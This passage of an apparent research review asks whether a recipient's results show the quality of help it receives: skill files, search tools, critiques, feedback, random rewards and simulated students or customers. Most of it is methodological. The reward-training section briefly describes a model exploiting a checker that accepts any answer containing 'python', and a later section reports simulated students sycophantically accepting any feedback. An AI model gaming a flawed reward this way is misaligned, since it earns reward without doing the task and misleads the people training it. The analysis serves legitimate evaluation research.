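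In each pair, the smaller model gained more points, but the larger one gained a bigger share of the points it could still gain. Whether strong or weak recipients benefit more therefore depends on the measure.

The score for following instructions also reveals more about the skills than the score for achieving the goal. Opus 4.8 scored 93.3 for achieving the goal without skills, which left little room for improvement, and 97.5 with them. Its score for following instructions rose from 59.8 to 88.0. A capable agent can fix a broken script without help, but it may not know that the developers of a tool have renamed its commands, or which method a company prefers.

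That advantage comes partly from the instruction-following score, which rewards choices that the skill recommends. An agent without the skill would make those choices only by coincidence or from prior knowledge. Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that some improvement is "expected by construction". A large gain shows that agents follow a skill, but a skill full of bad recommendations could also produce one.

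Some models gained little despite having ample room to improve. Nemotron 3 Nano, the weakest model, gained 5.5 points from 32.1. Kimi K2.6 gained only 7.1 points from 69.0, and the researchers concluded that it was not using the skills properly. But Kimi K2.6 gained 20.6 points in SkillsBench, which used different tasks and a different harness, and this was more than the average gain there. A small gain in one study is therefore weak evidence that a model can't use written instructions.

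### Search tools of different quality

Most of these studies compare help with no help, but *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares better and worse help, and measures its quality separately from the agents' results. The researchers collected 830 difficult factual questions and about 100,000 documents, and people checked which documents contained the evidence for each answer. Agents could search the documents with either BM25, which matches words, or Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a stronger tool that compares meanings. When the researchers searched for the full questions, the first five results included an average of 1.2% of the relevant evidence with BM25 and 14.5% with the stronger tool.

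Chen and colleagues also tested two of the models with perfect retrieval, giving them all the documents that contained evidence.

| Agent | Weaker search | Stronger search | Perfect retrieval | Searches per question with weaker tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | not tested | 23.2 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | not tested | 25.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% | 0.9 |

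All of these models are now out of date, but they differ enough in ability to show how it affects the comparison. The gap between the two search tools was 14 points with GPT-5, the strongest agent, and 7 with Qwen3-32B, the weakest. The questions were about obscure facts that even a strong model can seldom supply from memory, so better search could still help it a lot.

Qwen3-32B struggled mostly with searching. It answered 83.3% of questions correctly when it had the evidence, so it could read and combine the documents. But it searched less than once per question on average, even though it was instructed to use the search tool. When an agent searches so rarely, its accuracy can't depend much on how good the tool is.

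GPT-5 hid some of the difference between the two search tools by running many searches, which partly made up for the weaker tool's poor results. It found 62% of the evidence with the weaker tool and 79% with the stronger one, a gap of 17 points. GPT-4.1, which searched less than half as often, found 16% and 37%, a gap of 21 points.

Comparing different agents would still give the wrong ranking, because GPT-5 scored higher with the weaker tool than GPT-4.1 did with the stronger one.

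## AI models given uninformative feedback or random rewards

A critique describes what is wrong with an answer. People can reasonably criticise the same answer in many ways, so researchers often judge a critique by its effect. A model reads the critique and revises the answer, and the critique counts as good if the revised answer is right. But the model may have been able to fix the answer whatever the critique contained.

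Suppose a strong model has 40 wrong answers to revise. It fixes 20 when asked to try again, 24 when given a critique that identifies every error, and 20 when given a critique made of empty phrases. Compared with the first answers, the good critique seems to produce 24 corrections and the useless one 20. A weak model might fix 2 answers by trying again and 14 with the good critique, so its results would show the difference much more clearly.

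The basic control is to have the same model revise the same answers without a critique. The strong model makes 20 corrections this way. The good critique adds 4 more, and the useless one adds none.

### Revision without a critique

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used this control at OpenAI with models that summarised one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention the video game, and the revised summary placed the kingdom in Minecraft.

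Larger models improved their summaries both with and without critiques, while the smallest improved little or not at all. For the larger models, critiques led to better revisions than revising without them only when a model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful, which takes extra computation. The largest model may have done better still when it wrote eight revisions without a critique and kept the one it rated best, though the results were noisy.

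The same model wrote the summaries, critiques and revisions, so a critique probably gave the reviser little new information. People gained more from such critiques. They found a deliberately planted flaw 45% of the time with a critique and 27% of the time without one.

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison in mathematics. A model wrote eight solutions to each problem, revised each one over four rounds and took the most common final answer. In one version it criticised each solution before revising it, and in another it revised without a critique. The table gives the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

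| Model | Eight solutions, no revision | Revised without critiques | Revised with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.0% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.4% | 55.6% | 58.0% |

The smaller model gained 28.6 points from the whole procedure, but 26.2 of them came without critiques. Critiques added the other 2.4 points, or 12 problems, and added 1.2 points, or 6 problems, for the larger model. Both gains could be chance, but critiques never lowered a score on the four other sets of problems.

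Bilal and colleagues argue that the critiques supplied useful feedback and did more than add text. But the version without critiques also produced less text, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the extra text.

### What RealCritic measures

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests a model's critique by having the model criticise a solution step by step and then write a corrected version. The critique passes if the corrected answer is right. An earlier test asked models to criticise a solution and give a verdict, and counted the critique as good if the verdict was right. But graduate students who read a sample of these critiques judged about a third of those with right verdicts to be poor.

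Half of the original solutions are right, so a model that changed nothing would score 50%. Tang and colleagues report how far each model exceeds this baseline. But a model could also exceed the baseline by ignoring the original solution and solving the problem itself.

| Model | Solves the problems alone | Criticises and corrects other models' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 58.7% |
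| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 55.8% |

Four of the six models would have scored higher by ignoring the solutions. GPT-4o exceeded the baseline by 5.1 points, but it would have exceeded it by 8.6 points by solving the problems itself.

Scores also depended heavily on how well the model could solve the problems. When every original solution was wrong, Llama corrected 85% of those on school arithmetic and 19% of those on olympiad problems. On its own, it solved 93% of the arithmetic problems and 31% of the olympiad problems. This pattern does not show that the critiques were useless, because errors in easy problems may also be easier to find.

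Tang and colleagues saw that a model might write a new solution instead of correcting the old one. They used another model to check for this, and in a manual review of 100 critiques, 98% followed the required procedure. But a model can follow the procedure and still reach the right answer from its own knowledge. The same model writes the critique and the correction, and RealCritic has no condition in which the model revises without a critique.

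That omission matters for the study's most positive result. Only o1-mini improved by criticising its own solutions, gaining an average of 3.3 points across eight sets of problems. It lost an average of 2.9 points on six of those sets. On the other two, its first answers had scored at least 18 points below every other model's, and its revised answers caught up. If something simple, such as an unusual format, had spoiled those first answers, a second attempt without a critique might have fixed them equally well.

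### Attempts, prompts and information

Besides supplying information, feedback changes a model's prompt and gives it another attempt. Extra attempts alone can greatly raise the success rate. A model that solves a task 10% of the time will succeed at least once in four independent attempts 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Someone who gave it worthless feedback after each failure could easily credit the feedback with the rise. A stronger model that succeeds half the time would reach 94% in four attempts, so feedback of any quality could add at most 6 percentage points.

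Researchers can account for the effect of extra attempts by comparing feedback with resampling, in which the model starts over the same number of times. They can also use placebo help, which looks like real feedback but carries none of its information.

| Comparison | What could explain a difference |
|---|---|
| Feedback and the first answer | Extra attempts, the changed prompt or the information |
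| Feedback and resampling | The changed prompt or the information |
| Placebo and resampling | The changed prompt |
| Feedback and placebo | The information |

### Shuffled feedback for models that write tests

In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) used both controls with models that write tests for computer programs. Each test pairs an input with the output a correct program should produce, and a good test exposes faulty programs.

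The models wrote tests in three rounds. Between rounds, the real feedback listed which faulty programs each input had caught and which remained, using arbitrary labels in place of the code. The placebo had the same layout and number of caught programs, but the researchers shuffled which input had caught which program. They then measured the share of a separate group of faulty programs that the tests caught. The next table gives the differences in percentage points on 138 programming tasks.

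| Model | Placebo compared with resampling | Real feedback compared with placebo | Real feedback compared with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | −11.39 | +1.99 | −9.40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +4.47 | +0.28 | +4.75 |

The placebo, shuffled feedback, had nearly the same effects as real information about faults, harming the weaker model and helping the stronger one. The last column is therefore little evidence that the information itself caused these effects. Liang and colleagues suggest that the stronger model coped better with the more complicated prompt, while the weaker one failed tests because of formatting errors.

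These results don't show that the information in the real feedback was worthless. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of less than 2 points as negligible. The plausible range for the effect of real feedback over placebo was 0.1 to 3.9 points for Qwen2.5 and −1.4 to 2.03 for Qwen3.5, so they could not call either effect negligible or clearly useful. When they compared equal numbers of usable tests, the 1.99-point advantage of real feedback for Qwen2.5 became a 0.30-point disadvantage, but they added this analysis after seeing the results.

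The placebo also contained the correct number of caught programs, so the comparison between placebo and resampling includes any benefit from knowing that number. A placebo with invented numbers would have better isolated the effect of changing the prompt.

In another experiment, Liang and colleagues altered the inputs that a model had written, which gave them six more candidate tests per task. The share of faulty programs caught seemed to rise by 11 to 13 percentage points, but they had assumed that one accepted program's outputs were correct. When they removed tests on which other accepted programs disagreed, the change shrank to between −1.5 and +2.2 points. Calling the model two more times produced the same number of candidates and caught 6 to 19 points more of the faulty programs than altering the inputs did.

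### Showing a model its failed program

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested feedback on three small models that write code. The study used 290 cases in which a model had failed a programming task eight times. The model then got four more attempts in every condition. A case counted as solved if at least one new program passed the public tests and a set of hidden tests.

| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved out of 290 |
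|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 26 |
| Its failed program and the results of tests it had failed | 26 |
| Only the results of failed tests | 15 |
| Its failed program and generic advice (placebo) | 11 |
| Only its failed program | 8 |

No kind of feedback beat resampling, but the test results were clearly better than the placebo, which had the same layout and number of bullet points. Seeing a failed program seems to have held the models back, and the test results made up for it. The test results therefore helped a model that was already looking at its failed program, but a developer could have done as well by discarding the program and starting again.

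Test results and resampling each solved 26 cases, but each solved 20 that the other missed. The difference in their success rates could plausibly be anywhere from about −4.4 to +4.4 percentage points. Because both rates are only 9%, one method could still be considerably better.

İşcan also investigated why the failed program did harm. Prompts that contained it also told the model that its solution had failed and asked for a different one. In a follow-up, adding only this instruction to the task led to 23 solved cases, so the instruction explains little of the drop from 26 to 8. The models had the same number of attempts in every condition, but prompts with a program and test results were more than three times as long as the original task, so either the program or the added length could be responsible.

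A floor effect may also have limited the benefit of feedback, because these models were small and had already failed every task repeatedly. Feedback with test results solved 10 more cases than resampling when the failed program had passed at least a third of the public tests, but 8 fewer when it had passed none. İşcan noticed this pattern only after seeing the results. In follow-up experiments on the near misses, the two most promising kinds of feedback tied with placebos.

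### Training on random rewards

Feedback can also change the model through training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model being trained is the recipient and the reward is the help. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program checks them against an answer key. Right answers usually get a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. The training algorithm then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

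Checkers make mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of their effects. If the mistakes are random, a simple formula gives the share of the useful signal that remains:

remaining signal = 1 − share of wrong answers rewarded − share of right answers refused

A checker that rewards 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones leaves 70% of the signal, so the model should learn more slowly but in the right direction. If a coin flip decides every reward, right and wrong answers are each rewarded half the time, so no signal remains and the model should learn nothing.

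Gupta and Joshi describe an exception from *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 study by Rulin Shao and colleagues, in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Anyone who judged the rewards by the model's improvement would have thought the random ones nearly three quarters as good as the correct ones. Llama and OLMo 2 models, from other developers, gained little from random rewards or got worse.

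Less extreme errors can be equally hard to detect. In another experiment in the survey, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, which by the formula left only 20% of the signal. The model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30% of questions.

Bad rewards are easy to detect when a model can learn to earn them without solving the problem. In one experiment, the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model finished with 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A model can't exploit random rewards this way, because nothing it writes changes its chance of a reward.

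### Why random rewards might have helped Qwen

Shao and colleagues' explanation combines Qwen's existing abilities with a feature of the training algorithm called clipping. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Clipping discourages changing a probability by more than a set limit, typically 20%, in one update. Once a probability has passed that limit, rewards can't push it further, but they can still pull it back.

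With random rewards, pushes up and down cancel out on average until a probability passes a limit. After that, only the pull back remains. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, illustrate the consequence with two tokens:

| Starting probability | Lower limit | Upper limit | Average effect of random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 60% | Little change |
| 85% | 68% | 102% | Probability rises |

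No probability can exceed 100%, so the 85% token never reaches its upper limit. It can only fall below its lower limit and get pulled up again. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already does with high confidence. For Qwen, according to Shao and colleagues, this included a habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which helped it reach right answers. If a model's habits are less useful than Qwen's, strengthening them would not raise its score.

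Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen was confident largely because the problems were in its training data. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Problems | Completed by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Completed by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
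| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, often without enough information to work it out. It succeeded with older problems but failed with newer ones, which strongly suggests that its original training data included the older ones. Clipping and contamination can combine, since random rewards would make memorised answers even more likely.

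Part of Qwen's improvement also came from a low starting score. The base model did much worse on questions in a chat format, which it had not been trained to handle. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's apparent gains largely brought it back to the score it already reached without that format.

*Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026) disputes both the clipping explanation and the idea that only Qwen models benefit. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it found that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains, and that random rewards also improved some models from other families. It attributes the gains to the strength of the model.

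### New problems and a second model family

To rule out memory as an explanation, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems from random numbers, with 5 or 10 steps each. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of each length and tested it on another 300. Its results on these problems did reflect the quality of the rewards. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains that faded on the longer problems, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance.

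Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a broadly similar pattern, though it improved less. With correct rewards, Qwen eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts it had made before training, and Llama did not. Wu and colleagues conclude that Qwen is stronger at mathematics, but that this does not explain why it improved on MATH-500 with random rewards.

The arithmetic experiment is good evidence that random rewards do not teach new skills, but weaker evidence that memory caused the earlier gains. Wu and colleagues found that typical tokens in the 10-step problems had probabilities near 50%, where clipping has little effect. Random rewards would therefore have done little on these problems even if Qwen's confidence on MATH-500 had come from skill rather than memory.

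The rewards also differed. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers, because exact answers to these problems have many decimal places and a model would almost never have earned an all-or-nothing reward. The random rewards were still 0 or 1. A better test would use newly written competition problems about as hard for Qwen as those in MATH-500. AIME 2025 comes closer to this, and the gains from random rewards largely disappeared there, but it has only 30 problems, and they are much harder than those in MATH-500.

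The effect of random rewards depends on the model. Testing only Qwen would have suggested that it hardly matters whether rewards are correct, and testing only Llama that random rewards are useless or harmful. The comparison doesn't show whether memory, skill or habit explains the difference.

Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. They recommend that researchers include a random-reward condition, test more than one model family and use problems published after the model's training data was collected. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

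## Language models standing in for learners and users

In many tests of tutors and assistants, a language model plays the person who gets the help. Trying a tutoring program on real students takes consent forms, privacy safeguards, money and time, and some students drop out. A model told to act like a student is always available and can take the same lesson from ten different tutors. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes other uses for simulated students, such as giving new teachers practice and letting real students learn by teaching a simulated one. Developers of customer-service assistants use simulated customers in much the same way.

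The simulated person is the recipient, and the tutor or assistant is the adviser. Yuan and colleagues call the main difficulty the competence paradox. Developers ask a model trained to be broadly capable to show partial knowledge and act on misconceptions, but they argue that a prompt can't make the model "unknow" a method, so its expert knowledge continues to shape its answers.

Checking a recipient's first answers usually shows how much headroom there is for improvement, but this is less reliable with a simulated student. It may give a wrong first answer only because its instructions require one, so it seems to have 100% headroom when it has almost none. If it then corrects itself whenever anyone questions the answer, even a useless tutor will seem to have taught it something.

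### The same correction after good and bad feedback

In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026), seven models played students who had just given a wrong answer to a maths problem. They then read one of three kinds of feedback. Suppose a student has added ½ and ¼ by summing the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately. Targeted feedback tells the student to find a common denominator. Misaligned feedback addresses a different mistake, perhaps by suggesting that the student think about multiplication. Generic feedback says only that the answer is wrong.

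The table shows how often four of the models then gave the right answer to arithmetic problems.

| Model | Targeted feedback | Misaligned feedback | Generic feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 68% | 59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 89% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% |

With the last two models, a tutor who diagnosed the mistake would look barely better than one who only said "wrong". Asking the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference. In one case, a model given misaligned feedback corrected itself by reasoning that absolute values cannot be negative, a point that appeared only in the targeted feedback.

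Do and colleagues score each model by taking its correction rate after targeted feedback and subtracting the average of the other two rates. They report that this score falls as models become more capable. But they measure capability by the correction rate after generic feedback, which is one of the two rates in that average, so part of the relationship results from how the score is calculated.

Llama-3.3-70B also faced a ceiling effect. It still got only 11% of answers wrong after misaligned feedback, so targeted feedback could add at most 11 points. It added 2, about a sixth of what was possible. Llama-3.1-8B gained 5 points out of a possible 32, also about a sixth. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the larger model may have been just as sensitive to the content of the feedback as the smaller one.

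The test was demanding because the prompt did not tell the models which misconception had led to the wrong answer. The experiment also did not compare the models with real students, who may find a mistake themselves once they know there is one. Good and bad feedback looked much alike with these simulated students, but the experiment does not show how different they would look with real ones.

### Competence leakage in practice lessons

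In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) use the term "competence leakage" for when a simulated learner shows knowledge or skill beyond its assigned level. They examined conversations between teachers and simulated pupils designed for teaching practice. One pupil, Raphael, is meant to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so he should think 325 − 74 is 351. When a teacher asked how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325, Raphael's profile called for 315, but the model gave the right answer, 295.

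The study covered 3,339 pupil utterances in 130 transcripts. Human annotators had already marked where pupils departed from their profiles. Four language models then classified each departure, and the researchers classified the 22% on which fewer than three models agreed. The last two columns of the table below give shares of the departures.

| Lesson | Utterances | Departures from profile | Too much knowledge | Too much awareness of own errors or learning |
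|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, grade 1 | 958 | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Subtraction, grade 3 | 1,768 | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Identifying a substance, grade 5 | 613 | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

Pupils showed too much knowledge in roughly 8% of all utterances. The usual rate is probably lower, because the researchers selected only transcripts with at least one departure. They describe excess competence as the main problem in all three lessons, but in the adding lesson it accounted for less than half of the departures.

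Xu and colleagues then took cases of leakage from the subtraction and science lessons and asked five model configurations the same question the teacher had asked in each case. The next table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the original pupils, departed from the profile again.

| What came before the question | Subtraction | Identifying a substance |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 61.7% | 21.6% |
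| The original conversation, included in the instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| The original conversation, replayed turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A new conversation, with the model writing the pupil's part | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Four of the five configurations leaked least when given the question alone, so testing with single questions would probably underestimate the problem. Xu and colleagues suggest that in a conversation, the model's tendency to respond to the teacher competes with its instructions to keep the misconception. The original conversations may also have contained earlier leaks that the model built on. That would fit the lower leak rates when the model wrote the pupil's part from scratch.

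More capable models generally leaked less, but the comparison puts GPT-5.3-chat at a disadvantage because it had already failed every case used. Setting GPT-5.5 to reason at length slightly increased leakage in conversations.

Even without leakage, these pupils might not be useful for comparing tutors. In his profile, Raphael never learns to borrow in subtraction, however well the teacher explains it. This profile suits an exercise in which teachers practise finding out what a pupil thinks, but a model that followed it perfectly would make the best and worst explanations look equally ineffective.

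### Simulated and real students

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, January 2026) compared simulated students with real ones, using about 2,000 online conversations between maths tutors and middle-school students. A model read each conversation up to a certain point and wrote the student's next message, which the researchers compared with the student's actual message.

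Models guided only by a prompt gave right answers too often when simulating students. When the real student made an error, GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt made the same error only 2.2% of the time. Adding a summary of the student's behaviour in that conversation to the prompt raised the figure to 18.7%. Nobody knows how high it could go, since the same student might make a different error on another day. But because the simulated students are right too often, a tutor tested on them would face students who need less help than real ones.

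*Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) reports that the stronger of its 11 models scored far above the average student on questions from American school tests for grades 4, 8 and 12. Telling models to answer like an average student changed their scores, but no combination of model and prompt matched the average across grades and subjects.

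### Simulated customers

Assistants can also score better when simulated recipients are easier to help than real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used τ-bench, a test in which an assistant handles requests from airline and shop customers. Each customer has instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and a program checks whether the assistant made the right changes to a database. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customers in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant.

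The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one. Simulated customers tended to be polite and to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at once, while a real customer might say only that they needed help with a return. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". The simulated customer does part of the assistant's job, so an assistant that is good at asking for missing information has less chance to show it.

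The choice of simulator also affects an assistant's measured success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the assistant on τ-bench's shop tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who tested two equally good assistants with different simulators could easily mistake that 9-point gap for a difference between the assistants.

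Seshadri and colleagues also chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often the assistant had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. They then gave these tasks to people. The largest discrepancies among participants in the United States were at two levels:

| Difficulty | Success with simulated customers | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0% | 30.8% |
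| Moderate | 60% | 39.0% |

Simulators therefore overstated the assistant's performance on moderate tasks and understated it on the hardest ones. Regression to the mean probably exaggerates the understatement, because the same five attempts were used both to sort the tasks by difficulty and to calculate the simulated success rates. An assistant that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail all five attempts about a third of the time. Each difficulty level also had only three tasks.

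A test with one simulated customer would also not show how the assistant's success varies among real customers. The assistant succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for those who spoke African American Vernacular English.

### Limits on what the simulated learner knows

Simulated people, however realistic, are useful for comparing advisers only if they do better with good help than with bad.

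Yuan and colleagues want developers to state what a simulated learner knows, where its errors come from and how teaching changes it. They propose five levels of detail, from no stated limits to a learner fitted to data from real people. This would make it easier to check whether a simulation suits its purpose. They did not test whether it restores differences between tutors. The pupils in the leakage study already had detailed written limits and still exceeded them.

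A stricter approach is to remove the knowledge from the model. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to forget parts of the programming language Python. Its accuracy fell from about 85% to below 50%, then partly recovered after further training on a coach's explanations. The forgetting stage trained the model to give plausible wrong answers, so it may have learned to avoid right answers without losing the underlying knowledge. Some teaching moves predicted recovery, which suggests that the quality of teaching may matter. Comparing the coach with a deliberately poor one would test this directly.

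### Training on student data

Scarlatos and colleagues trained small Llama models on real tutoring conversations. These models resembled students more closely in language and behaviour than GPT-4.1 did, but matched only 5% to 8% of students' errors. The comparison did not test whether the models responded differently to good and bad tutors.

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate small model for each of 60 learners. The chess models predicted 51.5% of their players' moves, compared with 23.2% for GPT-5.4. After reading a tutor's guidance, they switched to the recommended move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. But the second test included no bad guidance, so a model that found the best move whatever the tutor said would score 100%. The chess and maths training examples also always ended with the student accepting the correction, which real students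 often don't do.

Yang and colleagues then used their simulator to train a chess tutor. Chess players judged 90.5% of its explanations free of misleading errors, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. However, their tutor's training also penalised it directly for misdescribing the board and rewarded a particular teaching style, so the better ratings don't show that the simulated student could distinguish good teaching from bad.

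The clearest evidence that training can restore the difference comes from Do and colleagues, who trained two small models on artificial examples in which students accepted targeted feedback and resisted the other two kinds. The difference in correction rates between targeted feedback and the other kinds rose by 56 percentage points for Qwen3-4B on arithmetic problems and by 25 on a set of real multiple-choice questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 45 and 9 points, respectively.

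The restored difference may still be the wrong size. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples to fit the researchers' idea of how a student should respond. If real students correct more of their own mistakes than the simulated students in these examples do, the trained models will exaggerate the advantage of a good tutor.

### Smaller models as pupils

Developers can also choose a pupil that really is weak, much as oversight researchers choose weaker judges. In *Teach2Eval* (2025), 26 models taught four small ones with 1 to 2 billion parameters each. Ranking the teachers by their pupils' results gave nearly the same order as Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The rank correlation was 0.91, compared with 0.78 when the teachers were tested directly.

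Weak language models acting as pupils can reveal differences between advisers. But Chatbot Arena measures how well models answer people's questions, and a model that answers well may still teach badly. Agreement with its rankings does not show that the pupils' results can be used to tell good teaching from useful answers.

A model's size alone is also a poor guide to how weak it is. Qwen3-4B was the smallest model in Do and colleagues' experiment, yet it corrected 92% of its arithmetic answers after generic feedback. Developers should test whether a model can solve the problems when it is not playing a student.

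### Checks against people

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare assistants broadly, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. These checks can expose a misleading simulator, but correcting it is harder. When the researchers rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect what they had learned about real customers, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale. Four models trained to imitate people or users also failed to match real people.

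Neither customer-service study shows whether simulators rank assistants correctly, because people used only one assistant in each study. A simulator that added 14 points to every assistant's score would still rank them correctly, but one that raised weak assistants' scores more than strong ones' would hide the difference between them. To find out which happens, researchers would need to test at least two assistants of clearly different quality with both people and simulators.

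For tutors, the equivalent check is whether people learn more from the tutor that simulated students favour. Such evidence is scarce. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies and found that only 10 measured human learning directly, and only one tested whether it lasted or carried over to new material.

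## What the cases share and which designs separate skill from advice

A recipient's results can hide the quality of help for several unrelated reasons, but sometimes the results show it plainly. The table groups the main cases by the reason that best fits the evidence.

| Reason | Cases | Did the quality of the help show? |
|---|---|---|
| Little headroom | The best customer-support agents; an agent doing routine telecommunications jobs; simulated students who corrected themselves once told they were wrong | Barely |
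| Recipient rejected bad advice | Chess players who knew their adviser was a casual player | Partly |
| Recipient ignored good advice | Doctors who scored 76% with GPT-4, which scored 92% alone; chess players who kept about half of their answers when a master disagreed; agents that never opened their instruction files | Partly or barely |
| Recipient was too weak | The weakest judge in the 2024 debate experiments; the beginner in the second Deception Chess game | Barely |
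| Help supplied what the recipient lacked | Judges of debates about hidden articles; models given invented rules; agents searching for obscure facts | Clearly |
| Recipient adopted nearly everything | SmolLM3-3B; students who never learned whether their chatbot was right | Clearly |

Some cases fit more than one row. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, for example, seems to have both ignored its instructions and had trouble using them.

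Few cases belong in the second row, because recipients seldom rejected bad advice without also rejecting good advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found the same pattern in ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When an AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own right answer 80% of the time. In the crossword model, f is therefore 0.34 and h is 0.20, compared with 1 and 0 for the ideal listener. Most of these people kept their first answer whether the advice was good or bad.

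### Six ways to separate skill from advice

| Design | What it can identify | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give recipients of each skill level good and poor advice | Whether skill hides advice quality | The groups differ only in skill, and the advisers only in quality | Many answers in at least four groups |
| Choose tasks the recipient fails alone | Whether the help contains something the recipient lacks | The tasks resemble those the help is for | Little chance to see harm |
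| Record an answer before the advice | How recipients treat right and wrong advice | Writing an answer down doesn't change how they respond | Extra time for every question |
| Add degraded or placebo help | What the information contributes | The versions differ only in their information | Another group, and often some deception |
| Limit the recipient's time or information | Whether help can replace what the recipient is missing | A hurried or uninformed expert resembles a less able person | A less realistic task |
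| Score the advice directly | Advice quality | The scorers know the right answers | Experts' time |

Only the crossed design tests concealment directly, but researchers can randomly assign advice more easily than skill. Strong chess players also differ from weak ones in age, experience and confidence. If advice quality affects strong players' results less, one of those differences could be the reason.

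Tasks that recipients always fail leave the most room for improvement, but bad advice can't lower a score of zero. To see both benefit and harm, researchers need tasks that recipients get right about half the time. They also have to measure unaided accuracy again after choosing the tasks, because regression to the mean will make some of the failed tasks look easier the second time.

Researchers can check whether recording a first answer makes people more attached to it by asking for first answers on a random half of the questions and comparing final scores on the two halves.

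Placebos can isolate the effect of one part of the help, such as the explanations that come with advice. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) taught people two chess tactics by recommending the best move in each of a series of puzzles. One group saw only the moves, another also saw placebo explanations, and a third saw the moves with explanations they could act on. Everyone then took a test. Since all three groups saw the recommended moves, a difference in scores between the last two groups would reflect what people learned from the usable explanations.

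Degraded advice has a known error rate, so researchers can compare advisers that are right 80%, 60% and 40% of the time. But recipients may notice a bad adviser and start ignoring it, which changes h and f as well as q. They are less likely to do so if researchers hide the errors among good suggestions from one adviser.

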